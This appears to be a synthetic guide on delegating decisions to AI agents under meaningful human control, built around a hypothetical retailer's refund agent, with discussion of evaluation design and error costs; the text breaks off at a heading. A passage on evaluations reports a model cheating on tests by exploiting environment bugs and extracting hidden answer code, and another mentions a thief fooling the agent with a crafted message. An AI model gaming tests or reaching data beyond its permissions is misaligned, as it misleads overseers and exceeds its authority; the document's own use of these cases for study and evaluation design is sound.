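# How firms can delegate work to rapidly improving AI and keep meaningful human control

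## Why delegating to AI is a continuing task

A firm delegates work to AI when it lets an AI system do a task or make a decision that an employee would otherwise handle. The firm remains answerable for the result. Many firms wrote their first rules for delegation when the AI was an assistant that drafted emails or summarized documents and left an employee to decide what to do with the text.

A hypothetical retailer wrote such rules a year ago. Its customer-service staff used an assistant to draft replies to refund requests, and the main rule was that a member of staff must read every draft before it goes out. The rule suited the tool, since a bad draft wasted only a few seconds of someone's time. Since then, the retailer has connected a newer model to its order database and payment system. The software now reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due and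 sends the money. The rule is still on the company intranet and nobody has technically broken it, but it protects very little because the expensive mistake is now a wrong payment, and the software sends payments without producing a draft for staff to read.

This could happen without anyone at the retailer being careless. The firm had divided work sensibly between people and software, but it kept the same division after the software changed.

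### Capability, autonomy and authority

The retailer's new software is an AI agent, meaning an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as changing a record or sending a payment. The tools are ordinary software connections. The model produces a request ("refund this order"), and another program carries it out.

People who discuss agents tend to confuse capability, autonomy and authority. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tries it. Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person directing it at the time. Authority is what the firm permits an agent to do, regardless of what it can do.

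Suppose a customer writes at three in the morning to say that her garden table arrived broken. She wants a refund and the cost of having the table hauled away. The retailer's refund agent has the capability to calculate and send the full amount, because the payment connection accepts any sum. It also has a lot of autonomy, because nobody is in the office. But the retailer has permitted it to refund only the price of goods, so paying for the haulage would exceed its authority, and a more capable model would not fix that. Other combinations are also common. An agent that sorts incoming mail all night and can only attach labels has plenty of autonomy but almost no authority. An agent that may send very large payments has a lot of authority, but little autonomy if a manager must approve each one first.

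The three also change for different reasons, so a firm can end up with an arrangement that no one there chose. Capability jumps when a supplier releases a new model. Authority changes, or should change, when someone in the firm approves it in writing. Autonomy often rises gradually as staff get used to an agent and stop watching each step, a habit that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has measured among users of its coding agent.

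### What makes human control meaningful

Having a human in the loop does little to ensure meaningful human control, though it is the usual reassurance. This was clear early in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" originated. People now use the phrase in many other contexts, as Veluwenkamp (2022) observes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. The account most useful to a firm comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to influence anything that matters. They instead propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

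The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge: if the facts had been different, the system's behavior would have changed accordingly. The paper's example of failure is an image classifier that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seems never to go wrong. Most of the wolf pictures it learned from had snow in the background, so it learned to detect snow, and it labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. A refund agent could fail in the same way. It might have an excellent record of approving claims for damaged goods but base its decisions on whether the customer attached a photograph. It would then reject an honest customer without a camera and pay a fraudster who sent a picture from the internet. Months of good accuracy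 figures would not reveal the flaw if the honest customers in those months mostly sent photographs.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow systems that work on probabilities, provided someone has set a reasonable threshold for the purpose. But they require that a firm be able to demonstrate and verify the system's responsiveness, so it can't rely on a supplier's sales presentation.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. In the military failure they describe, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Although everyone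 means well, the condition isn't met because no one has both kinds of understanding.

This arrangement is easy to find in a shop. The engineers who connected the refund agent know that it makes mistakes on orders that arrive in several deliveries, and they assume the head of customer service has taken that into account. She accepts that refunds are her responsibility, but nothing went wrong in the demonstration she saw, so she may not know about the problem.

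On this account, control does not require a person to be close to the action in time or place, so a firm can have it without approving every refund. A firm can also get closer to this kind of control by changing the AI's surroundings rather than its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A city might keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. Similarly, the retailer could send the agent only orders with a single delivery.

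A firm can have meaningful human control over an AI system and still use it unethically. For example, a retailer might knowingly set its agent to reject valid claims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account leaves open whether the system should track the reasons of the retailer, the customer or the legislator, so a firm has to decide that for itself within the law. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, so it gives no basis for predicting how many accidents a firm that meets both conditions will have.

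The account does explain well how control can lapse even when nobody at the firm changes anything. The head of customer service may have spent a month last spring learning what the agent gets wrong. If the supplier has since replaced the model, her knowledge is of the old one. The tracing condition may then no longer hold, even though she has as much authority as before.

### Who should decide, and why the answer moves

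Decision rights are the rules on who may make, approve, overrule or withdraw a decision. The term comes from organizational economics. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. Inside a firm, these rights nearly always have limits. For example, a machine operator may run and maintain a machine but may not sell it and keep the money.

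Their argument starts from how hard it is to transfer knowledge. Prices and quantities are easy to pass on, but an operator's feel for the quirks of one machine is hard to pass on, and they call this kind specific knowledge. A firm that wants to use specific knowledge can either bring it to the person who decides or give the decision to the person who has it. Giving that person the decision is often easier, but it creates two problems. The firm has to work out who should hold which decision rights (the rights assignment problem) and get the holders to use those rights for the firm's ends rather than their own (the control problem).

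As a firm moves a decision down from the chief executive's office, the costs of poor information fall at first, because people lower down know more about the case. The costs of inconsistent objectives rise, and on Jensen and Meckling's assumptions they rise faster with each step. The best level for the decision is the one where the sum of the two costs is lowest. At that level, moving the decision one more step down would save as much on information as it would add in conflicting objectives. The firm will still make some bad decisions there because of poor information and others because of conflicting objectives.

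An agent fits half of this picture rather well. The refund agent can read a customer's whole order history in a moment, so for routine claims the information cost of leaving the decision with it may be low. Its objectives are another matter, since it may lean toward whatever ends the conversation pleasantly. The other half fits badly. Jensen and Meckling's control system has two parts, measuring performance and then rewarding or punishing it, and the second assumes a self-interested person at the receiving end. Withholding a bonus from software achieves nothing. The firm can measure the agent as closely as it likes, but the consequences have to fall on the people who authorized it and look after it. (Economists also separate formal from real authority, the point being that whoever holds the information may in effect decide, whoever signs.)

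Jensen and Meckling thought the best allocation of decisions changes with information technology, the rate of change in the firm's environment and the technology of control, among other things. In two of their cases, new technology moved decisions in opposite directions. Mrs. Fields' Cookies acquired systems that gave headquarters detailed, timely information from its stores, and headquarters began to direct the stores daily, even hourly. J.C. Penney installed closed-circuit satellite television so that buyers in New York could show goods to store managers, who then did much of the purchasing themselves. A better AI model can likewise be a reason to delegate more or less. The firm has reason to delegate more if the new system makes the agent's errors easier to spot, but it may be right to return some decisions to a manager if the system gives her clear summaries of disputed claims whose files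 she previously had no time to read.

### How often the models change

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch found that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published this summer.

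It is easy to read too much into that number, because a change at the top is usually a small step. On Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is roughly two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty around any single model's score. Firms also do not switch suppliers whenever the ranking changes, so the better guide for a business is how often its own supplier replaces the model it uses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, version 4.6 in early February 2026, version 4.7 in mid-April and version 4.8 at the end of May. Those four releases run from about 150 points to about 158 in Epoch's table, so a customer who always took the latest version changed models three times in six months and ended up with a noticeably different one.

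A firm can stay with the version it has tested, but only until the supplier chooses to retire it. After that date, requests to the old model fail, so the refund agent stops working unless the firm has moved it to a newer model. A firm can avoid this deadline by running an open-weight model (one whose files anyone may download) on its own machines, but it then has to do its own maintenance, and its competitors' models keep improving.

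The successor will probably be better on average, but the retailer needs to know how well it handles refunds on orders with several deliveries, which a general index doesn't measure. The successor may handle these refunds perfectly and still have a new weakness that nobody in customer service has seen yet.

### Changing the rules as well as following them

Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997) used the term "dynamic capabilities" for a firm's ability to integrate, build and reconfigure its competences as its environment changes. These are capabilities of the organization, as distinct from those of an AI system. David J. Teece's *Dynamic Capabilities*, a summary on his own site, divides them into sensing opportunities and threats, seizing the opportunities, and reconfiguring what the firm owns and knows. At the retailer, sensing would mean noticing that the new model can handle split deliveries.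 Seizing would mean paying for a proper trial and then letting the agent take those orders. Reconfiguring would mean moving the clerks who used to handle them to contested claims and rewriting the permissions to match.

The long-standing criticism of dynamic capabilities is that the concept is circular. If a dynamic capability is the ability to adapt to change, then "firms with dynamic capabilities adapt to change" is true by definition and explains nothing. *How should a dynamic capability be defined*, a short comment on the concept, calls the 1997 definition somewhat tautological for this reason and points to later work that defines a dynamic capability only as a capacity to modify the firm's resource base. This arguably solves only part of the problem, because a firm can modify its resources quickly and still make them worse.

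Whether the changes benefit the firm becomes a separate question that someone can investigate. A firm running agents can replace "are we agile?" with questions it can answer, such as how many days pass between a model's release and the end of the firm's own tests on it, or when anyone last removed a permission from an agent.

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, offers an explanation for why those questions are awkward to ask inside a firm. He defines organizational learning as identifying and correcting errors. A thermostat set to 68 degrees does this by turning the heat on and off, which he calls single-loop learning because the setting itself is never questioned. Double-loop learning would include questioning whether 68 is the right temperature. He thought the overwhelming majority of learning in organizations was single-loop, because budgets,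 quality controls and audits all exist to keep work within an existing policy.

Difficult errors go uncorrected when fixing them would embarrass a person or a department. Argyris describes the top managers of a large newspaper who treated one another mainly as rivals and insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they got both, some errors had gone, but the difficult ones were hidden inside the new system and harder to reach than before. Argyris was generalizing from organizations that he and a colleague had studied, so his claim about "most organizations" deserves some caution, but many people who have sat through dashboard reviews will recognize the pattern.

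The retailer might have a good weekly report of wrong refunds and a team that adjusts the agent's instructions after each report. This is single-loop learning. The firm needs it, but it will not lead anyone to ask whether the agent should still be deciding these claims, or whether the old rule about reading drafts still serves a purpose. When models changed every few years, a firm could leave such questions to an occasional reorganization. With a new version every two or three months, it needs a regular time to ask them and someone who can do so without being penalized.

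### How far firms have got

The best-known figures on adoption come from consultancies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), published in August, is based on an online survey that ran from 4 May to 8 June and received 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Smaller shares reported scaling agents within any one function. Across all respondents, the figures were 12 percent in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing.

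Eight in ten respondents told McKinsey that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent saw any effect on their organization's earnings, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (2026). McKinsey describes that share as essentially unchanged from the year before. The survey answers don't establish the reason. Firms may have added AI to work they never reorganized, or running costs may offset the gains. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) mentions companies that limit their use of AI because of operating costs.

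In Deloitte's often-quoted 2026 report on AI in the enterprise, close to three quarters of companies expected to be using agents to at least a moderate extent within two years, but only about one in five had a mature model for governing them. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets future plans against current governance. Firms have two years to prepare, though they still have a lot to do.

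Both surveys come from consultancies that sell advice on the problems they found. Respondents rated their own organizations, largely using their own definitions of "scaling" and "mature", and nobody checked the answers against records. The figures are decent evidence that large firms are moving from trials of agents to regular use, but weak evidence about how well anyone controls those agents.

To keep the division of work between people and AI sound, a firm has to return to eight tasks whenever the model, the work or the rules change. It tests what current AI can do on the firm's own work and chooses which decisions to hand over. It sets out who may grant, use and withdraw authority. It arranges human review so that reviewers catch errors. It monitors agents while they work and makes sure someone can stop them. It raises or lowers their autonomy based on evidence, learns from use and from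 failures, and maintains the skills people need to supervise agents or take over from them.

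## Testing what current AI can do on the firm's own work

Suppliers usually announce a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks with a fixed marking scheme. The scores help a firm decide which models to try. The benchmarks don't cover split deliveries, so the retailer also needs a test built from its own refund claims.

### What a public score measures

The time horizon is one of the most widely quoted measures of AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reports it for the leading models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Task length is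 measured by how long the work takes people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours.

METR (2026) calculated in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore cuts the length of task the model can handle to about a tenth.

A firm that sends money to customers probably wants something nearer 99 percent. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The formula for the curve gives a rough idea, though:

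p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which gives a success rate of about 93 percent for a ten-minute task and 99 percent only for tasks of about 20 seconds. These extrapolations are probably too pessimistic. METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve, and that other reasonable curves can as much as double the 80% horizon. Still, the retailer can't infer from the headline 12-hour horizon that the agent would correctly handle 99 percent of refund claims that take a clerk ten minutes.

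The tasks are also tidier than most office work. They are self-contained, they have stated criteria for success, and a program can mark them. In an office, a customer's email may describe the wrong item, and the clerk who answers it knows things about the returns policy that nobody has written down. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when the marking covers the whole piece of work instead of only what a program can check.

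### Uneven ability across similar tasks

What people find difficult is a poor guide to what an agent will find difficult. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate of about 50 percent may be accurate for such a group as a whole, but it is misleading for most of the tasks in it. If the agent's results on refunds follow the same pattern, knowing which claims it always gets wrong is much more useful to the retailer than knowing its overall success rate.

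Recent results suggest that the dividing line may lie between work whose answers a program can check, such as coding, and work that calls for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research and found that they kept improving at the first kind but remained weaker at the second. When models designed new evaluations, the staff who scored them considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes press coverage of the findings. These tasks are very different from handling refunds, but a refund desk also has both kinds of work. The date a parcel arrived can be checked against records, while deciding whether a customer's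 story about a scratched table is plausible takes judgment. The retailer should test the two separately.

Agents also need more help in real work than a success rate suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers coding agents used by the company's own researchers. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't prove that the agents would have failed on their own, since a researcher may step in to save time or change the goal.

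In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses in-house data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks, and the forecasts built on them, greatly overstate how long a task an agent can manage in real research. He is a commentator arguing for a position, and AI research differs from customer service, but a firm with years of refund records can follow his preference for data from real work. In its own test, the firm should count successes with help separately from successes without it. An agent that needs a nudge in half its cases may be a good assistant during office hours, but not overnight, when nobody is there to help it.

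### Choosing the cases and fixing the answers

The firm starts by drawing past cases from its records. For the retailer, 200 claims would be a reasonable start. Most can be a random sample from the last few months, so that they resemble current work. The firm should choose the rest for being unusual, because a random sample may contain only two or three split deliveries and no example of two people claiming for the same order. Clerks are the best source of these cases, since they remember the claims that took all afternoon. For each case, the agent should see only what the clerk could see when deciding the claim. If the retailer connects the agent to today's order database, the agent will also see the refund the clerk eventually paid.

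Next, the firm decides what counts as correct, before the agent sees anything. Copying the clerk's old decision isn't good enough, because clerks make mistakes. Two experienced people can each work out the answer from the policy and then settle their differences. Where the policy allows several outcomes, they should list them all. This is slow and firms will want to skip it, but two well-known software benchmarks were flawed because of mistakes at this step.

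SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in 59.4 percent of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the full set, since the engineers did not re-examine the other 362. The most common fault was a test so strict that it rejected working solutions, for instance because they lacked a function name that the problem never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the problem description left out.

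OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 27.4 percent of the tasks broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each suspect task, put the share at 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI isn't neutral, because it sells models that these benchmarks rank, but it published several of the faulty problems from the first audit, so readers can check them.

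A marking scheme for refunds could have the same faults. It might fail the agent for sending one payment where the clerk sent two, or for breaking a rule about sale items that nobody put in its instructions. Faults in the agent's favor are easier to miss. OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems that a model tended to fail, so it could reveal little about tests that accept bad work. In the second audit, engineers picked a test that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks, while the review by AI agents did so in only 4.1 percent. The retailer's scheme would have this fault if it checked the amount of a refund but not which card received it. Someone should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

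The definition of a correct answer also has to cover how the agent got there. METR (2026) ran into this in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts as cheating any attempt to improve a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected a higher rate of this than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon depended on what the evaluators did with such attempts:

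| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Even the lowest has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though the evaluators say that its review changed none of their conclusions.)

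The retailer should set its own rule for scoring cheating before it sees any results, because afterwards someone will have an interest in the higher score. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default. If the refund agent finds the right amount by opening a file it has no permission to use, it has exceeded its authority, and it may do the same with real customers. This won't show in the final answer, so somebody has to read the logs.

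### Running and scoring the test

The agent should attempt each case several times, because it may handle the same claim differently on another day. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times on each of 15 models. Results varied between runs even with the setting that adds randomness turned off. One of their two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates a customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier researchers had found marking errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

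Their measure of consistency on a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always passes the task scores 1, and so does one that always fails it, because a firm can plan for either. An agent that passes four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability. The team tested only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so other agents may behave differently. But the results give firms good reason to measure consistency themselves rather than assume that a more accurate model will be more consistent.

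Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults, such as failed connections. Most models handled the faults well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The retailer can copy both checks with little effort. For example, it can check that a customer who writes "my table came broken" gets the same refund as one who writes "the table you sent has a cracked leg".

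When the firm scores the runs, it should count harmful errors separately from harmless ones. If the refund agent passes a simple claim to a clerk, it wastes a few minutes, but if it pays the wrong person or refuses a valid claim, a customer or the firm loses money. Rabanser and colleagues rate each violation as low, medium or high in severity and keep the resulting safety score out of their overall average, because the average would hide a rare disaster. On the customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. An AI model judged the violations, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution, but the retailer should clearly check the amounts first.

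### Keeping some cases unseen and repeating the test

The people who maintain an agent will adjust its instructions until it does well on the cases they can see. The firm should therefore have someone who doesn't write the instructions keep perhaps a third of the cases hidden, and use those cases only when it has a decision to make. If staff open a hidden case to find out why the agent failed, that case joins the visible set and a new one replaces it.

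A gap between the two sets needs investigation before anyone draws conclusions. When METR left out the roughly 15 percent of its tasks that are public, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop is more likely to reflect the model's strength on a few optimization tasks in the public group than a leak of those tasks into its training data. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the ones responsible for most of the drop. A firm with a couple of hundred cases will have the same difficulty, since a handful of them can change the result substantially.

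The firm repeats the test whenever the model, the agent's instructions or its tools change, which at the current pace of releases means several times a year. Tools matter because the software around a model affects its results. In January, METR (2026) moved its tests to a different software framework and compared five models on the same tasks in both, and two did significantly worse in the new one. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend re-testing over time, because databases and data formats change even when the agent stays the same.

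The cases will need revision too. In the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily game the task. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. When the retailer adds new cases, it should run the old model on them as well, so that it can distinguish a better model from an easier test. The retailer should also record which version of the model, instructions, tools and cases produced each result.

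### Signs that a test has gone wrong

Every model scores well on a test full of easy cases. A firm can spot this problem when a cheaper or older model scores about the same as the new one. Even specialists run out of hard tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it has. The retailer can find harder cases more easily, because its clerks take claims back from the agent every week and those claims can go into the next version of the test.

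Leaked answers show up as success on cases that the agent should not be able to solve. OpenAI first suspected a leak in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem required a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced it. The retailer can test for leaks by including a few claims that lack an essential fact, so the only correct response is to ask the customer or pass the claim to a clerk. If the agent instead produces the exact sum that the clerk once paid, it has probably found the old record.

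An average can also hide one bad category of cases. Suppose the retailer runs its 200 claims five times each and gets these results:

| Type of claim | Runs | Correct | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged item, single delivery | 500 | 492 (98%) | 2 |
| Change of mind | 300 | 295 (98%) | 1 |
| Disputed claim | 100 | 92 (92%) | 3 |
| Split delivery | 100 | 71 (71%) | 24 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 30 |

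A manager who sees only the bottom row might well approve the agent for everything, even though the overall score depends heavily on the mix of cases. Without the split deliveries, the agent would have scored almost 98 percent, and with more of them it would have scored much lower. The 95 percent also isn't an estimate of live performance, because the retailer deliberately included extra awkward claims. To estimate that, the firm would have to weight each row's score by its share of real claims.

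The 100 runs on split deliveries cover only 20 different claims, so 71 percent is a rough figure. A firm would need many more clean cases than this to show that an agent has earned more autonomy (see "Raising and lowering autonomy on evidence"). But 24 harmful errors in 100 runs are enough reason to keep split deliveries with the clerks for now.

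## Choosing which decisions to hand over

The retailer's test measured how often the agent gets refund claims right. To choose what to delegate, the firm also needs to know what happens when the agent gets one wrong, because an error rate that is trivial for one decision can be ruinous for another.

The firm should choose what to delegate by decision rather than by job. A refund clerk, for example, works out how much the firm owes a customer, judges whether a customer's story is believable, changes the bank account that receives a customer's refunds and occasionally closes the account of someone she suspects of fraud. An agent may be fit to make some of these decisions but not others, even though they all arrive in the same inbox.

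### Questions to ask of each decision

- How costly is an error?
- Can the firm undo it?
- How soon would anyone notice it?
- Can someone check the result more cheaply than they could produce it?
- Does the person affected have a right to a human decision?

A firm's estimate of what an error would cost should include the worst likely case as well as the usual one. A wrong refund on a set of glasses costs the retailer about as much as the glasses. If the retailer starts sending a customer's refunds to a thief's bank account, it can lose thousands.

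Whether the firm can undo an error often depends on how it arranges the work. A bank transfer is hard to recover once sent, but if the retailer holds every transfer until the next morning, a clerk can still cancel it. Adding such a delay may be easier than improving the agent.

Detection delay is the time between an agent's harmful action and the firm finding out about it. It tends to be longest for errors that benefit the customer. A customer who is owed a $60 refund and receives $40 will probably write in that evening, but one who receives $80 may never mention it, so the retailer could lose money every day while getting very few complaints. If a thief has changed the payout account, the real customer finds out only when a refund fails to arrive, perhaps weeks later.

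Some results take much less work to check than to produce. A program can compare a refund with the price on the order almost instantly. But a clerk checking whether an AI agent was right to believe a customer has to repeat the agent's work, reading the same messages and looking at the same photographs.

The law may rule out full delegation whatever the other answers are. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions include contracts and explicit consent, but in both cases the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A $60 refund probably falls below the threshold, but closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might meet it, so the retailer should take legal advice before delegating account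 closures.

For three of the retailer's decisions, the answers might look like this:

| | Routine refund | Change of payout account | Refusal of a disputed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Small | Large | Falls mostly on the customer |
| Can the firm undo it? | Usually | Rarely, once money has gone | Yes, if the customer objects |
| How soon would anyone notice? | Days for underpayments, perhaps never for overpayments | Often weeks | Only if the customer objects |
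| Is it cheap to check? | Yes, against the order | Only by contacting the customer another way | No |
| Right to a human decision? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, depending on what is at stake |

The firm shouldn't average these answers into a score, because an average can hide a dangerous combination. Account changes do badly on cost, reversibility and detection delay, so losses can continue for weeks before anyone looks.

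### Splitting work until someone can check it

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, gives a longer list of 11 task properties: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Several overlap with the questions above, but contextuality and subjectivity add to them. Contextuality is how much background information a task needs and how sensitive that information is. An agent that reads a customer's whole purchase history can leak more than one that sees a single order. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference. Two good managers could disagree about whether an annoyed customer deserves a voucher, so the firm can't simply mark the agent's choice right or wrong.

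The paper's most useful addition is a rule called "contract-first decomposition". A firm delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, it splits the task into smaller parts until each can be checked. Nobody can precisely verify the outcome of "Deal with this complaint", but the retailer can split it into finding the order, calculating the price paid and judging whether the damage is genuine. The agent can do the first two, because a program can check them against the database, and a clerk keeps the third.

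The rule has limits because some judgments cannot be split. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that people may disagree about subjective work even with a precise marking scheme, and that they may discover an error long after marking a task complete.

The right response to a failure depends partly on whether its effects can be undone. If they can, the system may reassign the task. If the task is critical and irreversible, the system should stop at once or pass the problem to a person. A refund agent could therefore retry a failed order search on its own, but it should stop or hand the case to a person if an identity check fails during an account change.

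Delegation also has overheads, such as specifying and verifying the work. Tomašev and colleagues would skip elaborate procedures for small, predictable tasks. They think a person may be cheaper than an AI for high-consequence tasks because of the cost of monitoring the AI.

The framework is conceptual, with no evidence that firms using it make better choices about what to delegate. Much of it is about future markets in which AI agents hire one another through automated contracts, and a retailer can ignore that part for now.

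### The refund agent in figures

The retailer can compare the agent with its clerks by adding the cost of handling a case to the expected cost of errors:

expected cost per case = handling cost + (error rate × cost of an error)

All of the figures below are invented.

| | Routine refunds | Changes of payout account |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 10,000 | 200 |
| Cost of an error | $60 | $5,000 |
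| Person: handling cost | $4 | $4 |
| Person: error rate | 3% | 0.2% |
| **Person: expected cost per case** | **$5.80** | **$14** |
| Agent: handling cost | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Agent: error rate | 2% | 1% |
| **Agent: expected cost per case** | **$1.50** | **$50.30** |

If the retailer hands routine refunds to the agent, it saves $4.30 a case, or $43,000 a month, and makes about 100 fewer mistakes. It loses $36.30 a case, or $7,260 a month, on account changes if it hands those over as well. The agent is more accurate on account changes than on refunds, so a manager who ranked decisions by the agent's error rate would wrongly delegate account changes first.

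The agent breaks even on account changes at the error rate p where its expected cost equals the clerk's:

0.30 + 5,000p = 14

p = 13.70 / 5,000 = 0.274%

A more general version is useful for other decisions:

break-even rate = person's error rate + (person's handling cost − agent's handling cost) / cost of an error

The agent saves $3.70 in handling costs on every case. On a routine refund, that saving covers the cost of an error rate 6.2 percentage points above a clerk's, so the agent could be wrong about 9 percent of the time and still cost no more than a clerk. On an account change, it covers only 0.074 points. The more an error costs, the closer the agent's accuracy must be to the clerk's.

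At the break-even rate, the agent would make roughly one mistake on account changes every two months. A month without one is therefore very little evidence that its error rate is below break-even (see "Raising and lowering autonomy on evidence").

The retailer can also reduce the cost of an error instead of waiting for a better agent. At the current error rates, the agent is cheaper on account changes if a mistake costs less than about $460. The retailer might let the agent make the change but allow no more than $400 to go to the new account until a clerk confirms the change with the customer. That confirmation is a checkpoint, where an agent must stop until a person or a fixed rule lets it continue.

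### Costs missing from the sum

The agent's cost of $1.50 per routine refund doesn't include human review. If a clerk re-examined every refund from the beginning, at the usual $4, the total would be $4.30 if she caught all of the agent's mistakes and $5.50 if she caught none, which would remove almost the whole saving. For account changes, the same $4 review would have to catch about 81 percent of the agent's mistakes before the agent and reviewer together cost less than a clerk alone. The section "Making human review catch errors" discusses whether a reviewer can do that.

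The sum also uses average error rates, which can hide errors that affect many cases at once. Clerks tend to make different mistakes, but every copy of the agent uses the same model and instructions. If an update causes it to misread discount codes, and one refund in ten involves a code, the retailer will make 1,000 wrong payments in a month instead of the expected 200. Account changes are worse because someone may cause the errors deliberately. A thief who finds a message that fools the agent can use it on 50 customers' accounts in one night and cost the retailer $250,000. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few underlying models makes simultaneous failures more likely. Checking the refund agent with a second agent built on the same model would therefore give less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

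People outside the firm bear some of the harm. The $5,000 is the retailer's loss when a refund goes to a thief, and it leaves out the three weeks the customer spends proving who she is. Wrongly refusing a valid claim might save the retailer money, so a manager who looks only at the firm's costs could judge an agent efficient when it is turning away customers who are owed refunds.

The retailer can add an estimate of the customer's loss to the cost of an error, but however large the estimate, the break-even error rate for account changes never falls below the clerk's 0.2 percent. The calculation will therefore never favor the clerk over an agent that is just as accurate. If the retailer thinks that some decisions should stay with a person even when the agent is equally accurate, it has to make that a rule.

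### When a less accurate person should decide

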